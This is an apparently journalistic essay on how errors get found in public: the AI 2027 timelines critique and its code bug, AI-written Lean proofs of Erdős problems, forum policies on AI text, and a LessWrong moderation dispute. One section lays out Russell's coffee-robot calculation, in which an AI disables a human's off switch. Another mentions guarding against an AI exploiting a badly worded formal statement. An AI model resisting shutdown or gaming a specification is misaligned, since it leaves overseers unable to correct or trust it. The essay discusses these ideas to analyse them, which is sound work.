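The intended formula can't fall below 1, so it no longer gives impossible values for the past. A commenter on the June reply had suggested essentially the same repair, keeping human progress steady and letting only the AI part grow exponentially.

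The June reply originally said that the critique was not strong enough to move the authors' overall median significantly. Lifland later crossed this out and wrote that it was plausible the resulting changes would do so. According to the AI Futures Project, fixing all the problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, along with a few smaller ones, moved the simpler model's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

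A better way to judge a thread like this is to list the objections that had no reply and ask which could change the result. A specific calculation that the author calls intuitively reasonable but does not redo belongs near the top of that list. Someone who instead counted the concessions in June could easily have concluded that the check was finished.

### Would a journal have caught the errors first?

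The authors said that hundreds of people had reviewed the scenario before it came out, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Gary Marcus, a prominent AI sceptic, received the full draft but said he had read only a little of it. A participant in a later LessWrong discussion noted that the timelines model had received far less review than the scenario. The authors haven't published a list of the problems these early readers caught, so outsiders can see only the ones they missed, including the unrepresentative graph, the backwards argument about release dates and the bug.

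Mowshowitz wrote in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that the way to get a critique as thoughtful as titotal's is to post a wrong answer online at length and then listen to the feedback. Titotal's critique arrived less than three months after the forecasts were published, when many journals would still have been waiting for referees' reports.

A journal referee might also have asked for equations, since the supplement had almost none, and for a comparison with past data. The authors said they had worked right up to a deadline. Lifland had planned to replace the graph with one from the actual model but ran out of time, and the RE-Bench section survived partly for the same reason. A journal's slower pace might have given them time to fix both problems.

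The bug would have been harder for a referee to find. The written description was too imprecise to show that the code differed from what Lifland intended, so someone had to run the code and notice that it gave absurd results for earlier years. Few referees would have done this unless the editor asked. If one had found the bug, though, a journal might have done more to get it fixed, because the editor could have refused to accept the paper until the authors dealt with it. On the forum, six months passed between titotal's objection and a full answer.

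### How the forecast has held up

The corrections moved the forecast later, but AI progress has since moved it earlier again. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%.

In their grading, METR's time horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the 2025 model that matched the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the faulty public graph. The error made the forecast look worse than it was, because anyone who judged it by that graph would have thought AI was well behind schedule when it was on time.

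According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August 2026, the team reduced its reliance on time horizons. It acknowledged that nobody knew which horizon would correspond to an automated coder, and that disagreement about superexponential growth could produce vastly different dates. Titotal had argued the second point 14 months earlier.

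Then in November METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speedup by that date below 4%. They now all think that an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They tried to work out why their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

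Titotal's corrections to the graph and the code still hold, but the authors have so far been closer on the speed of progress. Titotal had warned that the faster doubling METR saw in 2024 and 2025 might be temporary. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time for 2025 at about 135 days (4.4 months), almost exactly what the original model had assumed, compared with about 210 days historically.

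Titotal also said the model greatly understated its uncertainty. The November surprise supports this, although progress was faster than the forecasters expected. Titotal declined to offer a forecast of their own, so there is no alternative date to score.

The shape of the curve may remain in dispute because the measurements have become so imprecise. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's tasks had become so easy that they no longer distinguished well between the strongest systems.

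A new dispute has started over the November forecast. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) collected reactions from people who had shortened their timelines and from many sceptics. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts that METR's report is evidence about automating AI research, but argues it doesn't show that superhuman AI researchers would quickly lead to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. That step might depend on collecting data in other fields. The two sides disagree about which obstacles remain, so fixing a bug wouldn't settle the dispute.

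### An argument about an off switch

In arguments about AI alignment, people often accept the same calculation but disagree about whether it applies. In 2019, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote an article arguing that AI would have no drive to dominate people unless someone built one in. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objected in the comments on LeCun's Facebook post about the article, and others joined in, including Yoshua Bengio. Ben Pace, who works on LessWrong, copied the exchange to the forum.

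Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch it off before it finishes, and the robot can press a button that disables the human. Suppose fetching the coffee is worth 1 and the human will switch the robot off with probability q. The robot's expected reward is 1 − q if it doesn't press the button and 1 if it does. The robot therefore does best by pressing the button whenever q is above zero, even though it gets no reward for survival itself.

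LeCun did not dispute the mathematics, but replied that it would matter only if people clever enough to build such a machine were foolish enough to give it that objective without safeguards. In the example, a designer could give the robot a penalty c for pressing the button, so that it would press only if q exceeded c. Russell doubted that designers could foresee and properly penalise every harmful action, and the participants did not reach agreement.

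A mistake in the calculation would have been a decisive and easily recognised objection to Russell's toy example, but a decisive objection in the wider dispute would have needed a test that both sides accepted beforehand. They could have specified a kind of AI system, the safeguards its designers would use and a set of situations in which the system would benefit from disabling its supervisor. They would also have had to agree how often the system could disable its supervisor before LeCun would call the safeguards inadequate, and how rarely it would have to do so for Russell to call them sufficient. Without such an agreement, each could accept any new example and still deny that it was typical.

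### The LessWrong Review

LessWrong's annual Review lets readers reassess the previous year's posts. The delay is deliberate, because a post that seemed exciting when it appeared may look much less useful a year later. Posts from 2025, including titotal's critique, become eligible at the end of 2026.

There is little evidence that the Review corrects errors. Nobody seems to have counted how often a review has led an author to correct or withdraw a claim. The Review does produce rankings, but a post can rank highly because people found it useful or enjoyable. The site also links posts to prediction markets on how they will place, and the market for Greenblatt's post gave it a 13% chance of reaching the year's top fifty. The earlier shortage of written reviews suggests that many nominated posts may get votes without a detailed second reading.

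The Review would have come too late to find the main errors in *AI 2027*. Titotal had posted the critique within three months, the team had identified the speedup bug by December 2025, and Lifland and Kokotajlo had graded the first year's predictions by February. A year's delay is more useful for comparing a forecast with what happened. Reviewers can make that comparison easier to trust by listing the predictions they checked and saying separately whether they found the post valuable.

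### When experts disagree about what is promising

Careful reviewers may disagree about which research is worth doing. Suppose one expert picks the more promising proposal in each of many pairs of AI safety research proposals. A second expert then judges the same pairs without seeing those choices, and makes the same choice in 77% of them. That is better than random guessing, which would match about half, but the experts still disagree on nearly one pair in four.

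An answer that matches an expert's label can still be wrong. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and the labeler and the judge make independent mistakes at the same rate. They would agree 77% of the time if each were right about 87% of the time, since 0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77. A majority vote among three such people would be right about 95% of the time, so asking more reviewers would help considerably.

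But the experts might disagree because one cares more about a quick result and another about a small chance of a breakthrough. A third reviewer can then show which preference is more common but can't correct either of the first two. A 77% match fits both explanations. An author who receives conflicting reviews of a proposal can start to tell which explanation applies by asking each reviewer what result would change their mind.

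## Checking AI-written proofs on the Erdős problems site

When an AI system writes a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, nobody has to read it for wrong steps. People still have to decide whether the proof answers the intended question, whether someone answered that question decades ago, and what they can learn from the proof. Commenters on the Erdős problems site have done this often since late 2025.

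Thomas Bloom had to interpret the problems from the start, because Erdős sometimes stated them ambiguously. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (August 2026), Bloom added a comment thread for each problem in August 2025, using code that ChatGPT wrote. Most threads were short, perhaps a single remark that the problem looked hard. Terence Tao later started a community wiki that records what AI tools have contributed to each problem.

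"Open" on the site means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a solution without finding one. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten of the problems listed as open.

### An objection that Tao withdrew

That same month, Wouter van Doorn left the first comment on problem 1102, which is about sets of square-free numbers. These are whole numbers with no repeated prime factor, such as 30 = 2 × 3 × 5 but not 18 = 2 × 3 × 3. Van Doorn works for a customer service company and almost completed a master's degree in mathematics a decade earlier. In early November he posted progress he had made without AI, the argument that Tao challenged the same day and then accepted.

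Because Tao raised his doubt in the thread, van Doorn could answer it at once, and anyone who later has the same doubt can see how he resolved it. If Tao had been an anonymous referee, an editor might have rejected the argument before van Doorn could reply.

This worked because van Doorn understood his own argument. Someone who had pasted in a chatbot's proof would have had to ask the chatbot for a reply and couldn't have told whether it was any good. A Lean proof would have shown that Tao's objection had to be wrong, but not what he had misunderstood.

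### Problem 728, step by step

Problem 728 comes from a paper by Erdős and three co-authors. The problem is to determine how large the gap k = a + b − n can be if a! b! divides n! k!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n.

Without further conditions, the question is trivial. If b = n, then k = a, so both products equal a! n! and a can be as large as you like. Requiring a and b to be at most (1 − ε)n for some fixed ε above zero excludes such cases. Then some choices work and others fail. With a = 5, b = 3 and n = 6, k is 2, and 5! 3! = 720 divides 6! 2! = 1,440. With a = 6, b = 4 and n = 8, k is again 2, but 6! 4! = 17,280 does not divide 8! 2! = 80,640.

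On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto, now an undergraduate at Cambridge, announced a proof of Erdős Problem #728. GPT-5.2 Pro had produced an informal argument, and Aristotle, Harmonic's AI system, had formalized it in Lean. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, reports that the site's statement of the problem was vague, so it was unclear whether Barreto had solved the version Erdős intended. Commenters settled on a reading and agreed that the proof was only a partial result.

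The next day, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend the argument to the version they had settled on. Aristotle produced a Lean proof of the extended result on 6 January. It shows that for any constants 0 < c < C, infinitely many choices of a, b and n have a gap between c log n and C log n, with a and b both well below n.

The proof sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k. The number of ways to choose k things from m + k must then divide the number of ways to choose m things from 2m. We can check this one prime at a time. By Kummer's theorem, a prime p divides the second number as many times as there are carries when we add m to itself in base p.

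The failed example has m = 4 and k = 2. In base 3, 4 is written as 11, and 11 + 11 = 22 involves no carries. So 3 does not divide 70, the number of ways to choose four things from eight, although it does divide 15, the number of ways to choose two from six. The proof uses a counting argument to show that when the numbers are large, some m gives enough carries for every prime at once.

Lean could confirm all of this, but not which version Erdős meant or whether the AI systems had found the proof by themselves. Some people thought the second attempt had relied on a human's mathematical observation. Barreto explained that it hadn't, and Tao vouched for this. Tao described the problem as solved "more or less autonomously", after feedback on the first attempt.

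The next question was whether the solution was new. KoishiChan, a pseudonymous participant who had often found old solutions to problems that AI had apparently solved, searched the literature and found none for 728. Others asked Carl Pomerance, who had published a paper on similar questions in 2015. Pomerance replied on 11 January that a modification of that paper's argument should give a similar result, and then wrote it up. The solution seems to have been new, but it was close to what an expert already knew how to do, and asking Pomerance showed how close more clearly than KoishiChan's search could have.

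The proof also established less than its method allowed, which a proof checker would not flag. Tao noticed that the gap could be as large as exp(c√(log n)) for some small constant c, and Pomerance's note gave a similar bound with c = 0.8. For n = 10¹⁰⁰, log n is about 230, while exp(0.8√(log n)) is about 190,000.

Boris Alexeev, another participant, ran Aristotle again to simplify the Lean proof. Nat Sothanaphan, a software engineer and the most prolific commenter on the site, then worked with ChatGPT to rewrite it in ordinary mathematical prose. ChatGPT wrote much of the text, but Sothanaphan checked everything by hand to the standard of a journal submission. AI systems solved problems 729 and 401 within days, and people noticed that modified versions of the same argument solved them too.

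### What to check in a Lean proof

In the Hacker News discussion *Erdos problem #728 was solved more or less autonomously by AI*, an employee of Harmonic wrote that once a proof is in Lean, "there is no doubt that the proof is correct", assuming its author has formalised the statement correctly. Readers still have to check the formalised statement, which takes real work, though far less than checking the proof itself.

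The first thing to check is whether the file compiles. Rute (2025), writing on the Lean community's chat, said that proofs by cranks and AI systems often don't. The next is which axioms it adds. An author might reasonably assume an established theorem that is too hard to formalise, but in Rute's view every such axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. Rute wanted an updated version of Richard Lipton's advice to people who think they have settled P versus NP, with guidance on Lean.

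Readers then have to compare the formal statement with the original problem. When van Doorn proposed a disproof for problem 367, Tao used Google's Gemini to verify a key identity, and Alexeev used Aristotle to formalise the argument. In *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*, dwohnitmok quotes Tao as saying that a person wrote the final Lean statement by hand to stop the AI from exploiting a badly worded one.

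It is sensible to check the problem statement as well as the proof. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of five collections of Lean problems that confirmed 398 defects. Some of the supposed theorems had counterexamples. Others were vacuous, meaning that their conditions can never all hold, so proving them establishes nothing. A statement without such defects can still differ from the intended problem. An AI solution to problem 124 answered a question that Erdős had asked in later papers, but Bloom pointed out that an earlier paper, which people had cited as the source, contained a harder one.

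Finally, a Lean file may cover only part of the paper it accompanies. In October 2026, OpenAI released 719 manuscripts. One group concerns Mahler's conjecture about the volumes of convex bodies, and its Lean proofs cover selected geometric results but not the related inequalities for functions. That month OpenAI also withdrew three manuscripts on another subject because they shared a sign error. Checking the whole argument in Lean would presumably have caught it.

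### Whether somebody has already solved it

Early on Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted a proof for problem 333 and wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, it was the first Erdős problem an AI had solved autonomously before any human. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a paper published in 1977. Barreto admitted the mistake, said he had now made it twice, and asked everyone on the site to put more effort into searching the literature.

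Some old results are hard to find even for people who search carefully. After an AI-assisted solution to problem 281 appeared in January 2026, KoishiChan found that the problem follows quickly from a theorem by Rogers that only a few papers had cited. When nobody can find an earlier solution, it's worth asking who would know the relevant methods, as participants did for problem 728.

The wiki keeps separate lists for these outcomes. Jiang, Tao and colleagues counted the entries in September 2026. By then the wiki's editors had stopped updating the page, and its latest data were from 30 June.

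| Wiki category | Problems | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI standalone | 57 | Little human involvement; no comparable earlier work found |
| AI alongside literature | 24 | Little human involvement; comparable earlier work found afterwards |
| AI building on literature | 37 | Little human involvement; comparable earlier work known beforehand |
| Human–AI collaboration | 116 | Significant human involvement |
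| Literature search | 77 | AI helped to look for earlier work |
| Formalisation | 184 | Somebody formalised a listed proof or result |
| Rewriting | 9 | AI helped with the exposition |
| Computation | 3 | AI helped with calculations |

People later found comparable work for 24 of the 81 problems (30%) that AI had seemed to solve first, assuming no problem appears in both of the first two rows. That share could rise as people find more old papers. The counts can't give a success rate because the categories overlap, the lists include partial and incorrect results, and nobody recorded how many problems people tried.

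Larger efforts have also found many old solutions. A team led by Google DeepMind tried Gemini on 700 problems marked open and reported progress on 13. Quanta Magazine counts four of these as new solutions and nine as forgotten ones, whereas Jiang and colleagues count five and eight. Scientific American reported that AI had helped to change the status of about 100 problems to solved since October 2025, mostly through literature searches.

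### More proofs than people to read them

In the 20 months before September 2025, Bloom changed the status of 111 problems from open to solved, or five to six a month. By August 2026 the site listed 565 problems as solved. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, tracks 68 problems that were open that month and reports that people and AI systems have since solved 17 of them.

Bloom told Quanta that many submissions come from people who can't verify what their AI systems produce. They ask an AI to generate a proof, check it and write the paper, which may run to 100 or 200 pages. "But no human has read it, and no human is going to read it," he said.

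Bloom can't ignore amateurs, though. To his surprise, most of the new results had come from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models, at least until OpenAI disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026. Barreto's collaborator Liam Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the solutions he gets, so he has one chatbot session check another's work, and Barreto helps him find mathematicians willing to look at the result. In May, Price and Barreto published a solution to problem 1196 with Tao and several other mathematicians.

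Suppose volunteers have 100 hours a month and need five hours to check a proof. If 200 proofs arrive, they can check only 20, or 10%. If every proof comes in Lean and it takes half an hour to check the statement and axioms, they can cover all 200, but they have no time left to search the literature or explain anything.

Some of the people best able to do this work have lost interest or moved on. Noga Alon, a Princeton mathematician who estimates that he has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped working on them because he sees no point now that AI can solve them. Tao has stepped away from the site's community to get other work done. Van Doorn, by contrast, used to struggle alone, but now people contact him to suggest working together, and he enjoys turning AI proofs into simpler and more general ones.

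Mathematicians may also become less willing to post promising but unfinished work. In September 2026, Tao warned that even a rumour that somebody is working on a problem can set off a huge AI effort to solve it first (quoted in Willison, 2026). That could discourage comments like van Doorn's, which reported progress on problem 1102.

Quanta mentions no new rules on the site in response to any of this. In December 2025, Bloom had declined a suggestion to add AI features, writing in the Lean chat thread *the-story-of-erdos-problem-1026* (2025) that he wanted to "keep one small corner human". He left users free to use AI for their own solutions.

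### Understanding a result after Lean has checked it

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a refutation, found by their AI models, of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the hypothesis in 1999. It states that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the version of k-SAT with three variables in each clause, grows at least as fast as 2^(δn) for n variables and some fixed δ above zero.

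OpenAI's refutation came with a Lean proof, so experts could start simplifying the argument instead of spending a week looking for a fatal flaw, as they had with Deolalikar's paper. Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an "elementary refutation", which *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) cites alongside the two originals.

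Others worked out what the result means. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) gives a running time of

2^O(n log log n / √(log n)).

The exponent is n multiplied by a factor that shrinks very slowly towards zero. If we take logarithms to base 2 and ignore the constant hidden in the O, the factor is 0.66 when n = 2¹⁰⁰ and still 0.16 when n = 2⁶⁰⁰⁰. The same paper estimates that no algorithm of this type would beat existing ones on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. The observable universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms, so the discovery doesn't make any 3-SAT problem easier to solve in practice. The paper also points out that either refutation disproves a second conjecture, the Sparse Max-3-SAT Hypothesis, although neither company's paper had mentioned this.

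Hundreds or even thousands of published results had assumed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) to show that other problems are hard. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) show how to preserve weaker versions of many of these results using a conjecture from 1990. They prove it equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in about 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms don't contradict this claim, because they divide the exponent by a little less than √(log n). A counterexample would have to divide it by n^ε, which is far larger for large n.

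Not every AI proof gets this much attention. Henry Yuen proved a weaker form of a theorem about quantum games in 2016, and OpenAI announced a full proof in the summer of 2026. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumed that the full proof was correct because there was supposedly a Lean version. He was glad to see that it started from his own paper, but he needed time to digest it. He found OpenAI's account of the reasoning "interesting but opaque". Even the person best prepared to understand a correct proof may get little help from the material that comes with it. For similar reasons, First Proof, a trial in which mathematicians referee AI solutions, scores exposition separately from correctness.

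### Asaf Karagila and the unread Lean code

In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Partition Principle does not imply the axiom of choice. Under the principle, a set divided into non-empty parts can't have more parts than elements. This is obvious for finite sets but not for infinite ones. Asaf Karagila, a set theorist who had promised a bottle of whisky for a solution, was unimpressed and refused to award it.

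Karagila (2026) said in *Blog posts from 2026* that he had not read the Lean proof and did not intend to. Some readers called this a reason to disregard everything else he had written about the result. Karagila replied with a post explaining why he doesn't trust Lean code from AI.

His readers have a point if the question is whether the theorem is true. The Lean proof is the best evidence for that, and someone who hasn't examined it has little basis for doubting the result. But reading AI-written code line by line is a poor way to examine the proof. Someone who distrusts the code can compile it on their own computer, list its axioms, and read the final statement and the definitions it uses. If these are right, the theorem is proved, however ugly the code is.

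Whether mathematicians should study the proof is a separate question, and Karagila's view on it seems common. In November he wrote that most people he had talked to were in no rush to read OpenAI's papers and were debating whether to decipher them or move on. These were only his own contacts, but their reaction suggests that a field could end up accepting many theorems that nobody can explain.

### Forum rules on AI writing

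Lean can't check a conceptual argument about AI alignment, so a forum post that an AI writes in a minute may still take a reader an hour to assess. Forums have tried several ways to limit the time readers spend assessing such posts.

| Forum | Rule | Effect on readers |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong (March 2025) | Authors may put unedited AI text in a labelled section that readers can collapse, if the post makes sense without it | They can skip the AI text |
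| EA Forum | Software called Pangram checks posts, and the site labels those that it judges to be AI-written | They can decide whether to read the post |
| MathOverflow (October 2025) | Moderators will probably delete AI-generated mathematics and may suspend people who keep posting it | They should rarely see it |

LessWrong also allows authors to quote AI output to discuss it, if they label the quotation and say where it came from. The EA Forum describes its policy as a compromise between an authoritarian approach and a laissez-faire one. Posts with only a little AI writing may get no label. Authors can save a draft to see how the software will classify it, and can ask the moderators to change a label they think is wrong.

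MathOverflow's policy, *What is this site's policy on content generated by generative artificial intelligence tools?*, is the strictest. Users also lose any reputation points they earned from the deleted material. The policy protects volunteers' time, but it would exclude a correct proof like the one for problem 728, which the Erdős site welcomed.

Readers can't tell from any of these rules whether anyone has checked the argument. Van Doorn studies an AI's idea, simplifies it and writes his own proof, while someone else may post 200 pages they have never read. An "AI" label would fit both. It would be more useful to ask authors which parts they have checked themselves and whether they can answer objections without going back to the chatbot.

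## Setting the tone and moderating

People who complain about the tone of a thread may mean that critics are rude, that they are blunt about errors, or that they keep demanding justification. A comment such as "this proof is garbage and so is its author" is rude and gives other readers nothing to check. "Lemma 4 fails for n = 2" is blunt, but it is about the most useful comment a proof can get. A host who deletes both for being unfriendly will lose the report of a real error.

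Persistent demands are harder to judge. Suppose a reader asks for an example of some claimed phenomenon, rejects the one the author gives, and asks for another. This will eventually expose an empty claim, but if the claim is sound and the reader has misunderstood it, the author loses an evening and may not post again. An onlooker can't tell which is happening without judging the author's answers.

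### One paper on two blogs

In August 2010, commenters on Lipton's blog mostly discussed the mathematics of Deolalikar's claimed proof that P≠NP. Commenters on Computational Complexity, the blog Fortnow shared with the computer scientist Bill Gasarch, quarrelled about people.

Experts had already found the serious flaws in Deolalikar's paper by the time Gasarch published *My last post on the alleged P NE NP paper* (2010) on 17 August. Gasarch wrote that Deolalikar would "cease to be a serious researcher" unless he retracted the claim or fixed every flaw within nine days. He added that he knew of no other work by Deolalikar. One commenter asked what Gasarch had done, and another told two of the bloggers that they had long ago stopped being part of the research community. Gasarch then explained that he had expressed himself badly and had meant to praise the field for taking an outsider seriously.

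The underlying disagreement was about whether authors must withdraw a claim once specialists have found errors in it. One commenter, who had withdrawn incorrect work in the past, felt that generosity towards Deolalikar insulted everyone who admits mistakes. Another said the complaint was about established researchers who joked and gossiped without identifying a flaw, not about negative verdicts. This commenter contrasted those researchers with the critics on Lipton's blog, who had been serious even when they were negative.

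Both blogs discussed the same paper, so the subject alone can't explain the difference. One of Gasarch's readers credited Lipton's respectful attitude towards everyone who contributed. Timing probably mattered too. People went to Lipton's blog to look for errors, but a week later there was little left to find, and they argued about whether Deolalikar had behaved well, which no counterexample can settle.

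Polymath and MathOverflow had explicit rules as well as checkable claims. Gowers asked Polymath participants to be polite when pointing out that an idea was stupid, and asked the person who suggested it not to take offence. Under MathOverflow's house rules, questions should be clear and precise and have a definite answer. This rule probably keeps discussion civil partly by excluding disputes that nobody could resolve. A forum about AI alignment could easily adopt Gowers's rule, but adopting MathOverflow's would exclude much of its subject.

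### What studies of rudeness have measured

In the best-known experiment on rude comments, *The “Nasty Effect”*, Anderson, Brossard and colleagues (2014) showed a representative sample of Americans blog comments about nanotechnology, which most of them knew little about. Uncivil comments polarised participants' views of the technology's risks according to how religious they were and whether they already supported the technology. Anderson suggested in a UW-Madison news release that people often judge an unfamiliar issue by values they already hold.

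A later replication, *Gibt es den "Nasty Effect"?* (2020), surveyed 162 people at the University of Zurich and randomly assigned them to read about either nanotechnology or nuclear power. The effect appeared only for nuclear power, and it depended on people's existing attitudes. With roughly 80 people per technology, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Both experiments are relevant to journalists or officials who read a technical thread they can't follow, but neither provides evidence that rudeness stops a specialist from recognising a correct counterexample.

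In *Unprofessional peer reviews disproportionately harm underrepresented groups in STEM*, Silbiger and Stubler (2019) surveyed 1,106 scientists in 46 countries who had submitted papers to journals. They asked whether the scientists had ever received an unprofessional review, such as one that was cruel or attacked the author. The definition they gave respondents was meant to exclude reviews that were merely frank or harsh. Of those who replied, 58% had received an unprofessional review, and 70% of these had received more than one.

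White men were about as likely as other groups to have received an unprofessional review, but they reported less harm. Silbiger and Stubler estimated a 40% probability that a white man who received one would report no doubts about his scientific ability, compared with 30% for men of colour, 23% for women and non-binary people of colour, and 20% for white women and white non-binary people. Women and non-binary people of colour were also the most likely to say that the reviews had greatly delayed their careers.

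These figures come from people's own accounts of the harm. *Quantifying professionalism in peer review* points out that the respondents also selected themselves, and that scientists who remembered a cruel review may have been keener to take part. The 58% is therefore not a reliable estimate for scientists in general. Still, the survey gives a host some reason to think that rudeness will discourage some groups more than others, and the forum may lose readers who would have noticed what its regulars miss. None of these studies measured how many errors anyone found.

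### The ban on Said Achmiz

LessWrong's longest argument about tone is over persistent questioning of authors. Said Achmiz has commented there since 2010 and helped build GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the forum. He often asks authors for a definition or an example and tells them when he finds their answers inadequate. In 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, banned him for three years.

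Habryka (2025) estimated in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* that he had spent about 100 hours almost every year trying to change how Achmiz commented. Moderators had warned Achmiz several times, and in 2023 they limited him to three comments per post per week for three months. Habryka agreed that Achmiz had helped stop LessWrong from becoming a place where people only exchange compliments, but he feared that the site would fill with sneering that made readers feel superior without teaching them anything.

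According to Habryka, a typical exchange began with a short question that sounded like an accusation. The author wrote a long answer, and Achmiz dismissed it. If the author asked what standard they had failed to meet, Achmiz said he was only discussing the subject and wasn't judging anyone. Habryka guessed that answering a critical comment well takes about five times as long as writing it. At that rate, ten questions that each take six minutes to write would take the author five hours to answer.

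Votes may have made this worse. Habryka thought that only moderators and a few very active users were still voting by about the third reply, so authors could mistake a small group's opinion for the whole site's. However, he had not looked at the voting data and said he was not confident.

Raymond Arnold, another moderator, had written in 2023 that most of Achmiz's comments were reasonable and that the first couple in a thread were usually worthwhile. The trouble came from long exchanges on certain topics. If moderators act only on comments that score at least 3 out of 10 for badness, someone can keep posting comments that score 2.9 without giving them a reason to step in.

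Zack M. Davis, a LessWrong author and a friend of Achmiz, published an 18,000-word reply, *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”* (2026). Davis went back to one of Habryka's own examples, a thread under a post by Benjamin Hoffman about how to explain things. Hoffman claimed that his explanation of yeast would enable a reader to make hard cider from apples. Achmiz cited a warning in cider-making instructions that simple methods gave poor results. Habryka presented this as part of a pattern of insinuation but didn't say whether Achmiz was right. Davis also noted that Habryka had once called a 750-word comment by Achmiz in the same thread "a great comment".

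This is a serious weakness in the case for the ban. An author's distress may justify asking a critic to stop, but it can't show that the critic was wrong about the cider. But Davis's examples don't refute Arnold's point that the harm was cumulative, because a long series of exchanges can wear an author out even if many of the objections are correct.

Habryka also argued that moderators should punish veiled aggression more harshly because it is harder to catch. If an offence gains the offender g and moderators catch it with probability q, a penalty P deters it only if qP is greater than g. If the chance of getting caught is 10%, the penalty has to be more than ten times the gain. A commenter on *Banning Said Achmiz* objected that moderators also punish innocent people, probably more often when an offence is hard to recognise. If moderators wrongly impose a penalty of 10g on 5% of honest but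 blunt critics, the average loss across all such critics is 0.5g. Habryka agreed that the calculation should have included such mistakes.

### Whether critics drive authors away

Habryka had guessed that Achmiz discouraged more than half of the authors who had written over ten posts that Achmiz commented on. He named five, including himself and the bloggers Scott Alexander and Jacob Falkovich, and said there were dozens more. When Davis checked, Alexander had "no direct opinion" of Achmiz and remembered no personal experience with him. Habryka recalled discussing Achmiz with Alexander around 2019, and Alexander later said he basically trusted Habryka's memory. Falkovich had written in 2018 that his impression of Achmiz was negative at first but became positive once he learned that Achmiz was disagreeable on purpose.

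Other authors did complain. Duncan Sabien had withheld a post from LessWrong because of Achmiz, and Elizabeth van Nostrand thought the site would be better without him. Two more authors disliked his comments but opposed a site-wide ban or thought it enough for authors to ban him from their own posts. One of the two later reported liking several of his comments. A former reader said fear of Achmiz accounted for perhaps an eighth of their decision to drift away. This shows that he put some people off, but it doesn't support the claim about half the authors. Habryka said he would have made the same decision without any complaints from prominent authors.

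Whether a persistent critic helps a forum depends on how many authors he drives away and on what they would have written. Suppose 100 posts appear in a month, 40 of them are flawed, and readers find 30% of the flaws, leaving 28 unfound. A critic raises the share found to 50%, but ten authors who would each have written one post leave. If four of those posts would have been flawed, the same proportion as in the whole forum, the forum loses six sound posts and 18 flaws go unfound. If eight would have been flawed, it loses only two sound posts and 16 flaws go unfound. Davis expects mostly careless authors to leave, because he thinks people who care about the truth will welcome hard questions, while Habryka expects good authors to leave too. Nobody in the dispute seems to have counted the errors Achmiz found or the posts he prevented.

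A ban can also discourage other critics. Wei Dai wrote in the *Banning Said Achmiz* thread that criticism is already thankless, because people forget a correct criticism along with the post it refuted, while a mistaken one stays up beneath a popular post and embarrasses the critic. Dai expected the site to get less criticism rather than better criticism. Habryka replied that he and several other frequent critics would comment more if threads were less hostile. Another user said they were leaving in protest, and several people asked them to stay because they made useful criticisms without sneering.

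### Authors who moderate their own critics

Davis thought the ban was unnecessary because authors could already keep Achmiz off their posts, as eight of them had done. Habryka had announced this power in *[Meta] New moderation tools and moderation guidelines* (2018). Users with at least 2,000 karma could delete comments on any of their posts and ban people from commenting, while those with 100 could do so only on their personal blogs. Each had to choose a moderation style, ranging from "Easy Going" to "Reign of Terror". They could delete a whole thread without leaving a trace, although the site would send commenters their deleted text.

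Achmiz objected at once to deletions that nobody could see and asked for a public log of moderators' actions. Habryka liked the idea, and the site later added a log. Another commenter said that under the system authors have to judge a critic just when they are most likely to be biased, and are tempted to silence whoever criticises them most effectively. Ben Pace, a moderator, shared the worry about suppressing criticism, but said that some people are so unpleasant that an author shouldn't have to argue a case before getting rid of them. Pace suggested putting banned users' comments in a separate section, closed by default.

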